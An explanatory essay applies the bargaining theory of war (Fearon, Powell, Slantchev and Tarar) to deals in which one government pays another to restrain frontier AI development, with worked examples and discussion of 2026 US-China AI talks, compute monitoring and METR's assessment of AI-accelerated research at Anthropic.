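# Private information and incentives to misrepresent: what bargaining theory predicts for paid restraint in frontier AI

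## Why rational parties can miss a deal that both prefer

The bargaining theory of war, a branch of political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states that both want a province, for example, can split it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting would waste lives and money that an agreement would save. Both states know this beforehand, so it is odd that they ever fight. One of the theory's main explanations is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other cannot see, and has an incentive to misstate them.

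The same reasoning applies to strikes and lawsuits, and it would apply to a bargain in which one government pays another to stop or limit its development of frontier AI (paid restraint, for short). Frontier AI means the most capable systems that anyone can build at the time. Political scientists developed the theory for war, though, and the proofs are easiest to follow in that setting.

The economist Thomas Schelling had already set out much of this outlook in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling wrote that most conflicts are "essentially bargaining situations", in which what one side can get depends on what the other chooses to do. The two sides nearly always share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes, so a union may succeed by threatening a strike that never takes place. Interests are completely opposed in wars of extermination and almost nowhere else.

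### The puzzle

Wars are costly, yet they recur. Leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) considered both explanations important but set them aside to ask whether war could still happen between two states that each act as a single player and weigh the costs properly.

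Whoever wins a war, and whatever its size, both sides would have been better off with the same final outcome and no fighting. Economists call such a result inefficient *ex post*, or after the fact. Rational states were usually said to fight because each expected to gain more from war than it lost, but Fearon argues that this explanation leaves out the relevant alternative, a settlement. A theory of war has to explain why states that can foresee the waste do not agree *ex ante*, before the fighting starts, on terms that avoid it.

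Fearon also did not accept the older argument, which Kenneth Waltz had made famous, that wars occur because no authority above the states prevents them. The lack of such an authority explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose to when fighting harms both sides.

This framing of the question has since become standard. Lake and Wan (2025) describe it as a new paradigm and compare it to Galileo's imaginary vacuum, in which a moving body keeps moving. The theorist starts from an ideal world where negotiation works and war never happens, then looks for what makes negotiation fail. Lake and Wan also note a seldom acknowledged debt to the economist Ronald Coase, who had argued that people who can bargain freely and without cost will not pass up a mutual gain.

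### The bargaining range

The claim that a better settlement always exists has a short proof. Let x, between 0 and 1, be state A's share of the disputed prize, so that state B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A cA and B cB, both greater than zero and each measured as a fraction of the whole prize's value to the state that bears the cost. Suppose both states are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result, so an even chance at the whole prize is worth as much to them as a certain half.

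- For A, war is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which comes to p − cA. A therefore prefers any settlement in which x is greater than p − cA.
- For B, war is worth 1 − p − cB. B prefers a settlement when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + cB.

Every x between p − cA and p + cB satisfies both conditions. This interval is the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both sides prefer to the no-deal outcome (here, war). Its ends mark the parties' reservation values, the worst deal each would accept over no deal. A's reservation value is a share of p − cA, and B's is a share of 1 − p − cB.

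The range is cA + cB wide whatever the balance of power, because p appears in both ends and cancels out, though the range is cut off if it would extend past 0 or 1. Military strength determines where the range sits, and so who gets the larger share. The costs of fighting determine how much room there is to agree, and there is always some room as long as fighting is costly to both sides.

The costs cA and cB depend on how much each state values the prize, as well as on the damage war would do. Each is measured relative to the prize's value, so the more a state cares about the province, the smaller its cost term for the same damage. A state that cares enormously has a small cA even if the war would be bloody. The formula therefore includes the two things that states are most often unsure of in one another, capability and resolve. The term p reflects capability, which is what a party could achieve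 without a deal. The cost terms reflect resolve, which is how much cost and risk a party would bear rather than concede, and a lower value means higher resolve.

Fearon's example uses money in place of territory. Two parties have $100 to divide and may keep whatever split they agree on. Either can go to war instead. War costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Neither should take less than $30, but any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

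The example also shows that wars can't be explained just by both sides expecting to profit. Each side here expects to gain $30 from war, but each would do better with an even split.

Even when one side is much stronger, both can still prefer a deal to war. If we change Fearon's numbers so that A would win four times out of five, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, and A's share in any peaceful deal must lie between $60 and $100. B does much worse than before, but the range is still $40 wide. B also still has good reason to settle, since the alternative is to pay $20 for a one-in-five chance of winning.

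### What the proof takes for granted

Fearon names three assumptions behind the result and regards none of them as especially strong.

One assumption is that there is a true probability p that state A would win a war. The two states may not know p, and their estimates may differ. But if they are rational, they know that only one value of p can be right, and therefore that there is some range of deals both would prefer to war, even if they do not know exactly where it lies.

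The proof also assumes that states do not like gambling for its own sake. It holds for risk-neutral states, and risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. A party that would rather have a sure $45 than an even chance at $100 will settle for less than a risk-neutral one. If both parties are risk-averse, a range exists even if war destroyed nothing of value. Fearon compares a leader who likes risk to a compulsive gambler, who keeps accepting bets that can be expected to end in the loss of the state and the regime. He doubts that many such leaders have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.

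Finally, the issue must be divisible, so that the parties can reach a point inside the range. This assumption looks the weakest, and it suggests a third explanation for war besides secrecy and broken promises. If the only possible outcomes are "all to A" and "all to B", as with a throne that only one person can hold, both might fall outside the range, and a rational war could follow.

Fearon accepts that an indivisible issue can block a deal, but doubts that this explains much. Most disputes between states have many parts, which the parties can trade against one another. If the thing in dispute cannot be divided, one side can pay the other for it. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898, before the Spanish-American War, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia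 families apparently did over construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War began with a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne, and in principle the two candidates could have alternated. Doubtless nobody proposed this, because it would have broken so many conventions that no government could have won domestic support for it. Fearon argues that when an issue cannot be divided, the reason is usually domestic politics or custom, and seldom the nature of the issue itself.

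Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. If two states fight over a territory that cannot be split, A wins it with probability p and the war destroys a fraction d of its value, so A can expect p(1 − d) and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If they instead draw lots with the same odds, A can expect p and B can expect 1 − p, so both do better. This holds even for states that like risk, since the lottery offers the same gamble without the destruction. But the loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the territory, just as arbitration is worth little to two companies in a contract dispute if the loser can go to court afterwards. A deal that both sides prefer therefore exists, and the difficulty is getting them to keep it.

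This logic seems right, though the stakes in real bargaining divide less smoothly than a line from 0 to 1. In a later paper on bargaining over things that are themselves a source of power, Fearon grants that perfect divisibility might not hold in some settings. Schultz and Goemans (2019), in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war*, observe that states could in principle bargain over all their combined territory but have historically kept to much narrower claims with well-defined edges. Neither observation rules out paying the difference in cash.

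### Why ignorance is not enough

If a better deal always exists, the parties may fail to find it. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and that the fighting then settles the disagreement. According to a review from the Hoover Institution, Blainey studied three centuries of wars and was struck most by how optimistic leaders tended to be at the start.

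Shared optimism rules out a deal only when it inflates the parties' total expected winnings by more than the combined costs of fighting. In the $100 example, fighting costs each side $20. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives $80 to both. If each instead puts its own chance of winning below 70 per cent, each values war at less than $50, and both would prefer an even split. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, two rivals might both go to war expecting to win.

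Emotion might lead two states to disagree in this way, and Blainey's own account relies on national moods that have little basis in fact. Complexity might also lead them to disagree, if analysts in two capitals reason from the same evidence to different forecasts. Fearon finds both explanations plausible but counts neither as fully rational. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it. Economists call this the common prior assumption. Under this assumption, rational states can disagree only if they have different information.

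Private information is anything relevant to the bargain that one party knows and the other does not. For a state on the edge of war, it might be the quality of its troops, its battle plan, its allies' promises, or how long its people would tolerate the fighting. Resolve can also be private, which takes the argument beyond Blainey. Two governments might agree on who would win and still go to war because one misjudged how much the other cared and demanded too much.

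Even so, private information alone does not explain why the parties miss a deal. Each state knows that the other has secrets, and so has good reason to distrust its own estimate. Both would gain by sharing what they know, since that would give them a common forecast and show them where the bargaining range lies. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. If asking would have brought an honest answer, then the Germans' ignorance was a disastrous choice. Scholars of lawsuits had already faced a similar puzzle. They first explained costly trials by saying that the two sides expected different verdicts, and later traced those expectations to what each side privately knew about the strength of its case.

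The theory therefore has to explain why the parties don't tell each other what they know. Part of the answer is that a party can gain by misrepresenting itself. Suppose that in the $100 bargain the odds are still even and A's cost is still $20, but B's cost of fighting could be either $20 or $5. B knows which it is, but A does not. Game theorists call these two possible versions of B its types. The first type would accept anything above $30, while the second holds out for more than $45. If A asks, both types will claim to be the second, because A would then offer more, so A learns little from the reply. Suppose A thinks the tougher type is unlikely and offers $31. If B is the tougher type, it refuses, they fight, and A gets an expected $30. An offer of $46 would have avoided the war and left A with $54.

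Both sides in that case wanted a deal, and one existed, but they missed it because B knew something the other side didn't and would have gained by lying about it. Fearon calls this the combination of private information and incentives to misrepresent it. The only other explanation for war between rational states that he finds as convincing is a commitment problem, in which the parties can see a deal that suits them both but one of them would later gain by breaking it.

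States always have secrets and temptations to break promises, as Fearon concedes, so neither can explain on its own why one dispute ends in war and another in a treaty. The outcome depends on particulars, such as how much is hidden and how much damage a fight would do, so explaining it requires a model of the specific bargain.

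## Paying a state to hold back its AI, set out as a bargain

In paid restraint, one government (the paying state) offers compensation to another (the restraining state) for giving up or limiting its development of frontier AI. The payment could be money, technology, access to AI systems the paying state has built, security guarantees or sanctions relief. Proposals usually have the country that leads in AI paying one that lags, but the theory would also apply if the lagging country paid the leader.

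Fearon's terms carry over with little change. The translation is an inference, since Fearon was writing about war.

| In the theory of war | In paid restraint |
|---|---|
| Two states want the same province | One state could develop frontier AI, and another wants it not to |
| A deal divides the province | A deal fixes how much development stops and what the paying state gives for it |
| Without a deal, the states fight | Without a deal, development continues, perhaps under sanctions or sabotage |
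| Capability is the chance of winning | Capability is the AI that a state could build |
| Resolve is the cost a state would bear over the province | Resolve is the cost and risk a state would bear to keep developing |
| A reservation value is the smallest share a state would accept | The reservation values are the smallest payment one state would accept and the largest the other would make |

Let r be the smallest payment that the state holding back its AI would accept, and v the largest that the other state would make. Any payment between r and v leaves both governments better off than no deal, so the bargaining range is v − r wide. Even if restraint is all or nothing, the payment can take any value, which removes most of the worry about stakes that cannot be divided.

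The restraining state's r is the difference between what it expects if it develops and what it expects if it holds back unpaid. By holding back, it may lose more than profits and weapons, because the paying state may keep developing and pull further ahead. A government that fears domination would therefore ask for a high price even if it expected little commercial gain from its own models. The paying state's v is the difference between what it expects with and without the other state's restraint.

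### When the alternative is continued development

Fearon's proof that a bargaining range always exists relies on war destroying things that the two states could have shared. Continued AI development need not destroy anything, and it might bring the developing state new industries, medicines and weapons. Its government may well prefer that future to the present. Two states that fail to agree on AI restraint could therefore end up with more in total than they have now.

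A range of prices acceptable to both states therefore exists only if v is greater than r, that is, if restraint is worth more to the paying state than development is to the restraining state. If one government values its option to develop at 60 and the other would pay at most 40 to stop it, no price suits both, and the talks should fail even if neither side has misjudged or misled the other. Unlike a war, then, a collapse of talks on AI would not prove that the two sides had missed a settlement both preferred.

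The dangers of AI can restore the range. Stafford and Trager (2022) observe in *The IAEA Solution* that a new technology often brings private benefits and widely spread risks, citing the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms drove a wave of selling that briefly wiped out over a trillion dollars of wealth. In a bargain over restraint, any harm the restraining state's AI might do at home lowers r, and any harm it might do to the paying state raises v. Shared danger therefore widens the range from both ends, as the costs of fighting do in the theory of war.

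Suppose development would bring the restraining state gains of 70. If its leaders expect harm of 10 to their own country, developing is worth 60 to them. If they expect harm of 50, it is worth 20. If they expect harm of 80, it is worth −10, and the government would do better to stop even without payment. But it would still rather be paid, so it has a reason to hide how worried it is.

Few governments doubt that war is costly, but they disagree much more about how dangerous frontier AI is, so they may also disagree about whether there is anything to bargain over. Restraint by one country removes only part of the danger, since the paying state's own systems might cause the accident that both fear. The paying state should therefore include in v only the danger that the other side's restraint would remove.

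A paying state can also deliberately make the no-deal outcome worse for its rival. Export controls on advanced chips, for example, limit what the rival can build and so reduce the payment it can hold out for. The paying state also loses sales, so the no-deal outcome hurts both sides, as war does. Lifting the controls could then be part of the payment.

### A running example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. The option to develop frontier AI is worth either 20 or 60 to the restraining state, in units that could be billions of dollars. These two possible values define the restraining state's two types. Its government knows which type it is, but the paying state does not, and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the lower value and 0.4 to the higher. Restraint is worth 80 to the paying state in either case, and both governments know this.

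- If the option is worth 20, any payment between 20 and 80 leaves both governments better off, and a deal creates a joint gain of 80 − 20 = 60.
- If the option is worth 60, the payment has to lie between 60 and 80, and the joint gain is 80 − 60 = 20.

A deal is therefore always worth making, and its average joint gain is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44. The example deliberately leaves out the case in which no deal could benefit both governments, so whenever they fail to agree, they miss a gain they could have shared.

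A payment of 70, for example, would be acceptable to the paying state and to either type of restraining state. But the paying state would much rather pay 25, which is enough if the option is worth only 20. It also can't safely offer the average value of the option, which is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36, because a state that values its option at 60 would refuse, and one that values it at 20 would receive 16 more than it needed.

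The example's most important simplification is probably that it fixes v at 80. The more a country stands to gain from developing its AI, the more the paying state is likely to fear that AI, so in practice v would tend to rise with r. The example also treats restraint as all or nothing and assumes that both governments keep their word.

### Proposals to share the benefits of AI

No one has published an estimate of what it would take to buy AI restraint, but several researchers have considered what a leading AI state could offer and why. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), surveys efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits and identifies three motives behind calls for them. Some advocates want faster growth in poorer countries, and some want those countries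 to have their own AI industries and a say in how the technology develops. The third motive, which is geopolitical, comes closest to paid restraint, because a leading state could make access to the benefits conditional on following safety rules.

A shorter summary under the same title, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, adds that sharing could make a dangerous race less intense by reducing what a country expects to lose if it comes second. In the bargain, this lowers r, because a government that can count on part of the winner's gains gives up less when it holds back.

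Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that a state or company could share, and each would make a different sort of payment for restraint:

- **Development resources**, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. These are the inputs to frontier AI, so a paying state that handed them over would be helping the other side do what it had just promised not to do. The GovAI researchers themselves warn that this form of sharing could spread dangerous capabilities.
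- **Access to finished AI systems**, for instance at subsidised prices. Clare and colleagues think this might be relatively easy to arrange, provided that someone guards against misuse. It would also leave the recipient dependent on the supplier, which could use that dependence as leverage.
- **Money**, such as a portion of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue from AI-driven growth. Recipients could spend it as they liked, but it would be hard to set up and would give them no part in building the technology.

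The researchers also warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread the benefits anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models has been falling. A government will not hold back its AI in return for benefits it expects to receive regardless.

Most of the GovAI work concerns low- and middle-income countries without frontier AI programmes. These countries might accept a small payment, but they have little AI development to give up. Restraint would matter most in what the researchers call frontier AI states, which in January 2025 meant mainly the United States and China.

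*Chips for Peace*, a proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, is closer to a bargain over development itself. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate frontier AI at home and agree not to spread dangerous systems. Members would share the benefits of AI, partly to compensate one another for the burden of regulation. The restraint is partial, and the states that compensate others accept it too. A country that has to regulate its AI companies gives up less than one that has to close them, so it should be willing to accept less compensation.

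### Trading technology for restraint

In a preliminary draft from July 2022, Stafford and Trager formally model a deal in which the payment is technology. They took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that forgo nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

The model has two players, a leader and a laggard, who do research over many periods. Discoveries arrive at random, and each player builds up a stock of knowledge. An advance immediately benefits the player who makes it, but some advances turn out to have side effects that harm both players. The first player to reach a distant threshold, which represents transformative AI, wins a prize, and the other suffers a loss. Nobody knows in advance when that will happen. In each period, a player can also share some of its discoveries.

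In the deal Stafford and Trager analyse, the laggard stays out of one line of research and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The two no longer spend money finding the same things twice. The laggard receives technology the leader has already tested, so it doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes. With less pressure to race, both can take more care before they deploy something risky.

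The researchers find that sharing technology can secure a deal in cases where cash cannot. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be too far ahead for the laggard to catch up and will have no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, and this threat gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

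Whether the players race depends on how far apart they are. When everyday AI advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. When those advances are worth more and the prize for finishing first is also large, the players avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to make a deal. For high stakes in general, the researchers conclude that avoiding a race requires a gap that is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that has almost caught up presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up.

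In the basic version of the model, each player sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager then relax this assumption and find that deals can still hold when neither side can perfectly check whether the other is complying. This is a weaker kind of secrecy than in the running example, where the paying state does not know what the other side's option is worth. If the leader could not see how far behind the laggard was, the laggard would presumably want to look close enough to be worth a deal, though this too is an inference from the model.

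The deal must also distinguish the technology the leader shares from the technology the laggard gives up. Critics of the nuclear treaty have long worried that civilian help spreads knowledge useful for weapons. This distinction may be harder to make for frontier AI, since a single general-purpose model can have both harmless and dangerous uses.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are the most likely parties to a large bargain of this sort, and so far they have agreed mainly to talk. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments had agreed to hold a further exchange on the risks and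 benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts saw some value in the new working groups, but that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

The two governments describe the agreement in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" and an exchange "in November 2026". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The Chinese text did not use the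 term. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

The leaders differed more on the purpose of the talks. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China's foreign ministry then welcomed further exchanges with Washington but insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

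On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined the American plans for the dialogue. The two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plans included no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

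Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and again the accounts differ. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and for human control of AI, but mentions no military agreement. Neither government has explained how such an agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

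It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the report of Bessent's remarks mentions a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, a commentary in the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. The governments may have meant the leaders' meeting to count as the exchange.

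None of these accounts reports either government offering to pay the other to hold back its AI. Bessent maintained in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Access to advanced chips is the closest thing in the talks to compensation. Roytburg described looser American chip controls as one of Xi's main requests in September, but the US Commerce Department tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chips would also be awkward compensation for restraint, since they are among the things a country most needs to build frontier AI.

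## Hidden capability and hidden resolve

A government entering a negotiation can hide its capability, its resolve or both. Its capability affects what both sides get without a deal, while its resolve affects only the terms it will accept.

The $100 bargain illustrates the difference. With even odds and costs of $20 each, war is worth $30 to each side. If B's army is secretly better than A thinks, and B would win 70 per cent of the time, war is worth $50 to B and only $10 to A, so A has misjudged its own prospects as well as B's. In the earlier case, where fighting would cost B only $5, war was still worth $30 to A, so A had misjudged only what war was worth to B.

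The running example is a case of hidden resolve, because the paying state knows what restraint is worth to it but not what the other side will accept. With hidden capability, the paying state would be unsure of both. A strong AI programme would threaten it more than a weak one, so restraint might be worth 50 if the programme were weak and 100 if it were strong, instead of a fixed 80 (these numbers are also invented). If the other side accepted a low offer, that would be partly bad news, because it would suggest that the programme was weak and its restraint worth less. The added uncertainty makes hidden capability harder to bargain over than hidden resolve.

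States that agree about their relative strength can still fail to reach a settlement because each side's resolve is hidden from the other. Fearon goes beyond Blainey in making this point. Washington and Beijing could agree on whose AI is ahead and still miss a deal if one of them underestimated how many years of sanctions the other would tolerate to keep developing.

### When both sides expect to win

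Disagreement about strength can still destroy a bargain, as it did when both sides were certain of winning the $100. To find the exact condition, write pA for the chance of victory that A gives itself, and pB for the chance that B gives itself. A will not take less than pA − cA of the prize, and B will not take less than pB − cB. Both can be satisfied only if these demands add up to less than the whole prize, which means that

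pA + pB < 1 + cA + cB.

If the two sides share the same estimate, pA and pB add up to 1 and the condition always holds. As the sum rises above 1, the bargaining range shrinks and eventually disappears. With costs of $20 each, A might give itself a 90 per cent chance of winning and B might give itself 40 per cent. A then wants at least $70 and B at least $20, which leaves $10 to bargain over. If B's confidence rises to 60 per cent, B wants at least $40, and no division of the $100 satisfies both.

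Political scientists call this mutual optimism. In paid restraint, it would occur if the leader were convinced that its rival will never catch up and the rival were convinced that it soon will. The leader would pay little for restraint it thinks it doesn't need, and the rival would ask a high price to hold back in a race it expects to win.

Two fully rational states probably could not get into this position knowingly. Fearon cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who showed in 1976 that rational people who start from the same prior beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be the same. A different estimate from someone equally rational is evidence, so both should revise their estimates until they agree.

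In 2007 the political scientists Mark Fey and Kris Ramsay argued that mutual optimism cannot explain war between rational states. Suppose each government has secret good news about its own army. When each sees that the other is also willing to fight, it should infer that the other has good news too, and become less confident. Fey and Ramsay studied a class of models in which either side can secure peace by choosing to negotiate, and proved that war never happens in them. They gave the example of two governments connected by a telephone hot line. If both know that they are about to fight, at least one will want to call the other with a proposal that the other will accept. In their view, models that end in war after a refused offer get that result only because they rule out further proposals before the fighting starts.

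Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject this. They agree that optimism is only a starting point and that a theory must show how it leads to fighting. They argue that it does so by tempting a state to gamble on a low offer.

Their standard model fits the $100 bargain with costs of $10 each. B is either weak, with a 25 per cent chance of winning, or strong, with a 75 per cent chance, and only B knows which. War is worth $15 to a weak B and $65 to a strong one. A can offer $65, which either type accepts, and keep $35. Or A can offer $15, which leaves A with $85 if B is weak but leads to war if B is strong, and that war is worth only $15 to A. The low offer is the better bet whenever the probability that B is strong is below

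k = (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + cA + cB),

where ph and pw are the strong and weak types' chances of winning. Here k is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71 per cent. War breaks out when A is optimistic enough to make the low offer and B is strong enough to refuse it, and in no other case. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that mutual optimism is both necessary and sufficient for war in this model.

The hot-line objection still has some force against this version. Once B refuses $15, A knows that B is strong, and A would rather pay $65 than fight. Slantchev and Tarar reply that A learns everything from a refusal only because B has just two types. If B is equally likely to have a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of winning, A does best to open with $15, and a refusal rules out only the weakest type. If A could make a second offer, it would offer $40, which the middle type would accept and the strongest would refuse.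 A can therefore still be too optimistic just before war.

Their more basic reply is that the hot line would make B's refusal uninformative. Refusing signals strength only because it leads to war, which a weak B would not risk. If every refusal brought a better offer, a weak B would refuse too. Slantchev and Tarar also show that if A can always keep the talks going and no war can start without A's consent, peace is certain, but A never concedes anything, however strong B is. They call this result "silly" because a state ready to fight would need its opponent's permission. They argue that peace requires the consent of both sides.

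Slantchev and Tarar seem to have the stronger argument about war, because no government can force another to stay at peace on terms it likes less than fighting. Their assumption also suits paid restraint in one respect, since a state can keep developing AI whether or not the paying state wants to keep talking. But the hot line is more realistic for AI than for war. A government that turns down an offer in March can accept a better one in June, and only time is lost in between. Mutual optimism would therefore be more likely to delay a deal than to rule it out for good, though neither pair of researchers draws this inference. Delay can still do harm when the technology is advancing.

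### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

The less two governments can observe of each other's AI programmes, the further apart their estimates can drift. The physical part of a programme is the easiest to follow, because chips have to be made or bought and large data centres are hard to hide. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

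It is harder to tell who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, but warns that its figures for individual frontier developers are more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data. Ownership is a poor guide because some developers rent most of their computing power. Anthropic, for instance, rents some from Google, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that this capacity has to be subtracted from what Google's own researchers can use.

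Someone with an accurate count of a developer's chips still wouldn't know how many were used to train a particular model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) had typically been too high for the company's Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable available at release. Anthropic had made a similar correction in early 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, in a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

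The figure matters because legislators have used 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article, notes that it is the threshold in both California's and New York's AI safety laws. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. In Kaplan's view, computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but observers can no longer infer much about a model from the size of its training run.

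Developers have usually kept these numbers private for competitive reasons. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, conceded that publishing them was a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

One reader on the forum LessWrong saw the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). If a developer can reach the frontier with less computing power than expected, smaller and less conspicuous clusters matter more. Another reader replied that "most" does not rule out that the largest Claude models exceeded 10²⁶, which is a fair reading. The disclosure also covers only one company, and McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors.

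### The models nobody outside has used

Anyone can test a model once a company has released it. The Chinese developer Z.ai publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of its GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI could place it six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Such tests show only the minimum that a developer can do, because the developer may have a better model that it has not released.

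Anthropic disclosed scores for three unreleased models in Kaplan's article, using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The best of them scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. As 机器之心 observed, that gap of 6.9 points is wider than the step between two successive public models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Another country that judged Anthropic only by its released models would have underestimated its capabilities by more than that step.

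Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published a different measure, pretraining loss, for OpenAI's models in November. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Pachocki proposed that developers use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. The two companies' figures suggest that it is an unreliable guide to finished models, because it misses later gains from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

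Kaplan also worried that developers could make their loss look worse than it needs to be. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company facing a limit could adjust its training to raise its loss while barely harming the finished product. Faking a poor score on tests of finished models is harder, since the company must either sell a worse product or lie. A paying state would therefore want measures of capability that are hard to fake.

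The companies cannot see inside each other's labs either. OpenAI reported a loss figure for an unreleased model from November, but Anthropic did not know how that model would score on the capabilities index. Comparisons of released models are also imperfect, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's in their public versions.

### An outside look at Anthropic

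Independent researchers probably got their closest look yet inside a frontier developer when METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR published the assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August to October, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

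METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's capabilities index, gave 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

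Unreleased models also affected this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities had jumped once and then continued at the old pace, but the internal models make that argument hard to defend. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own staff, who follow the industry for a living, had not expected a substantial acceleration.

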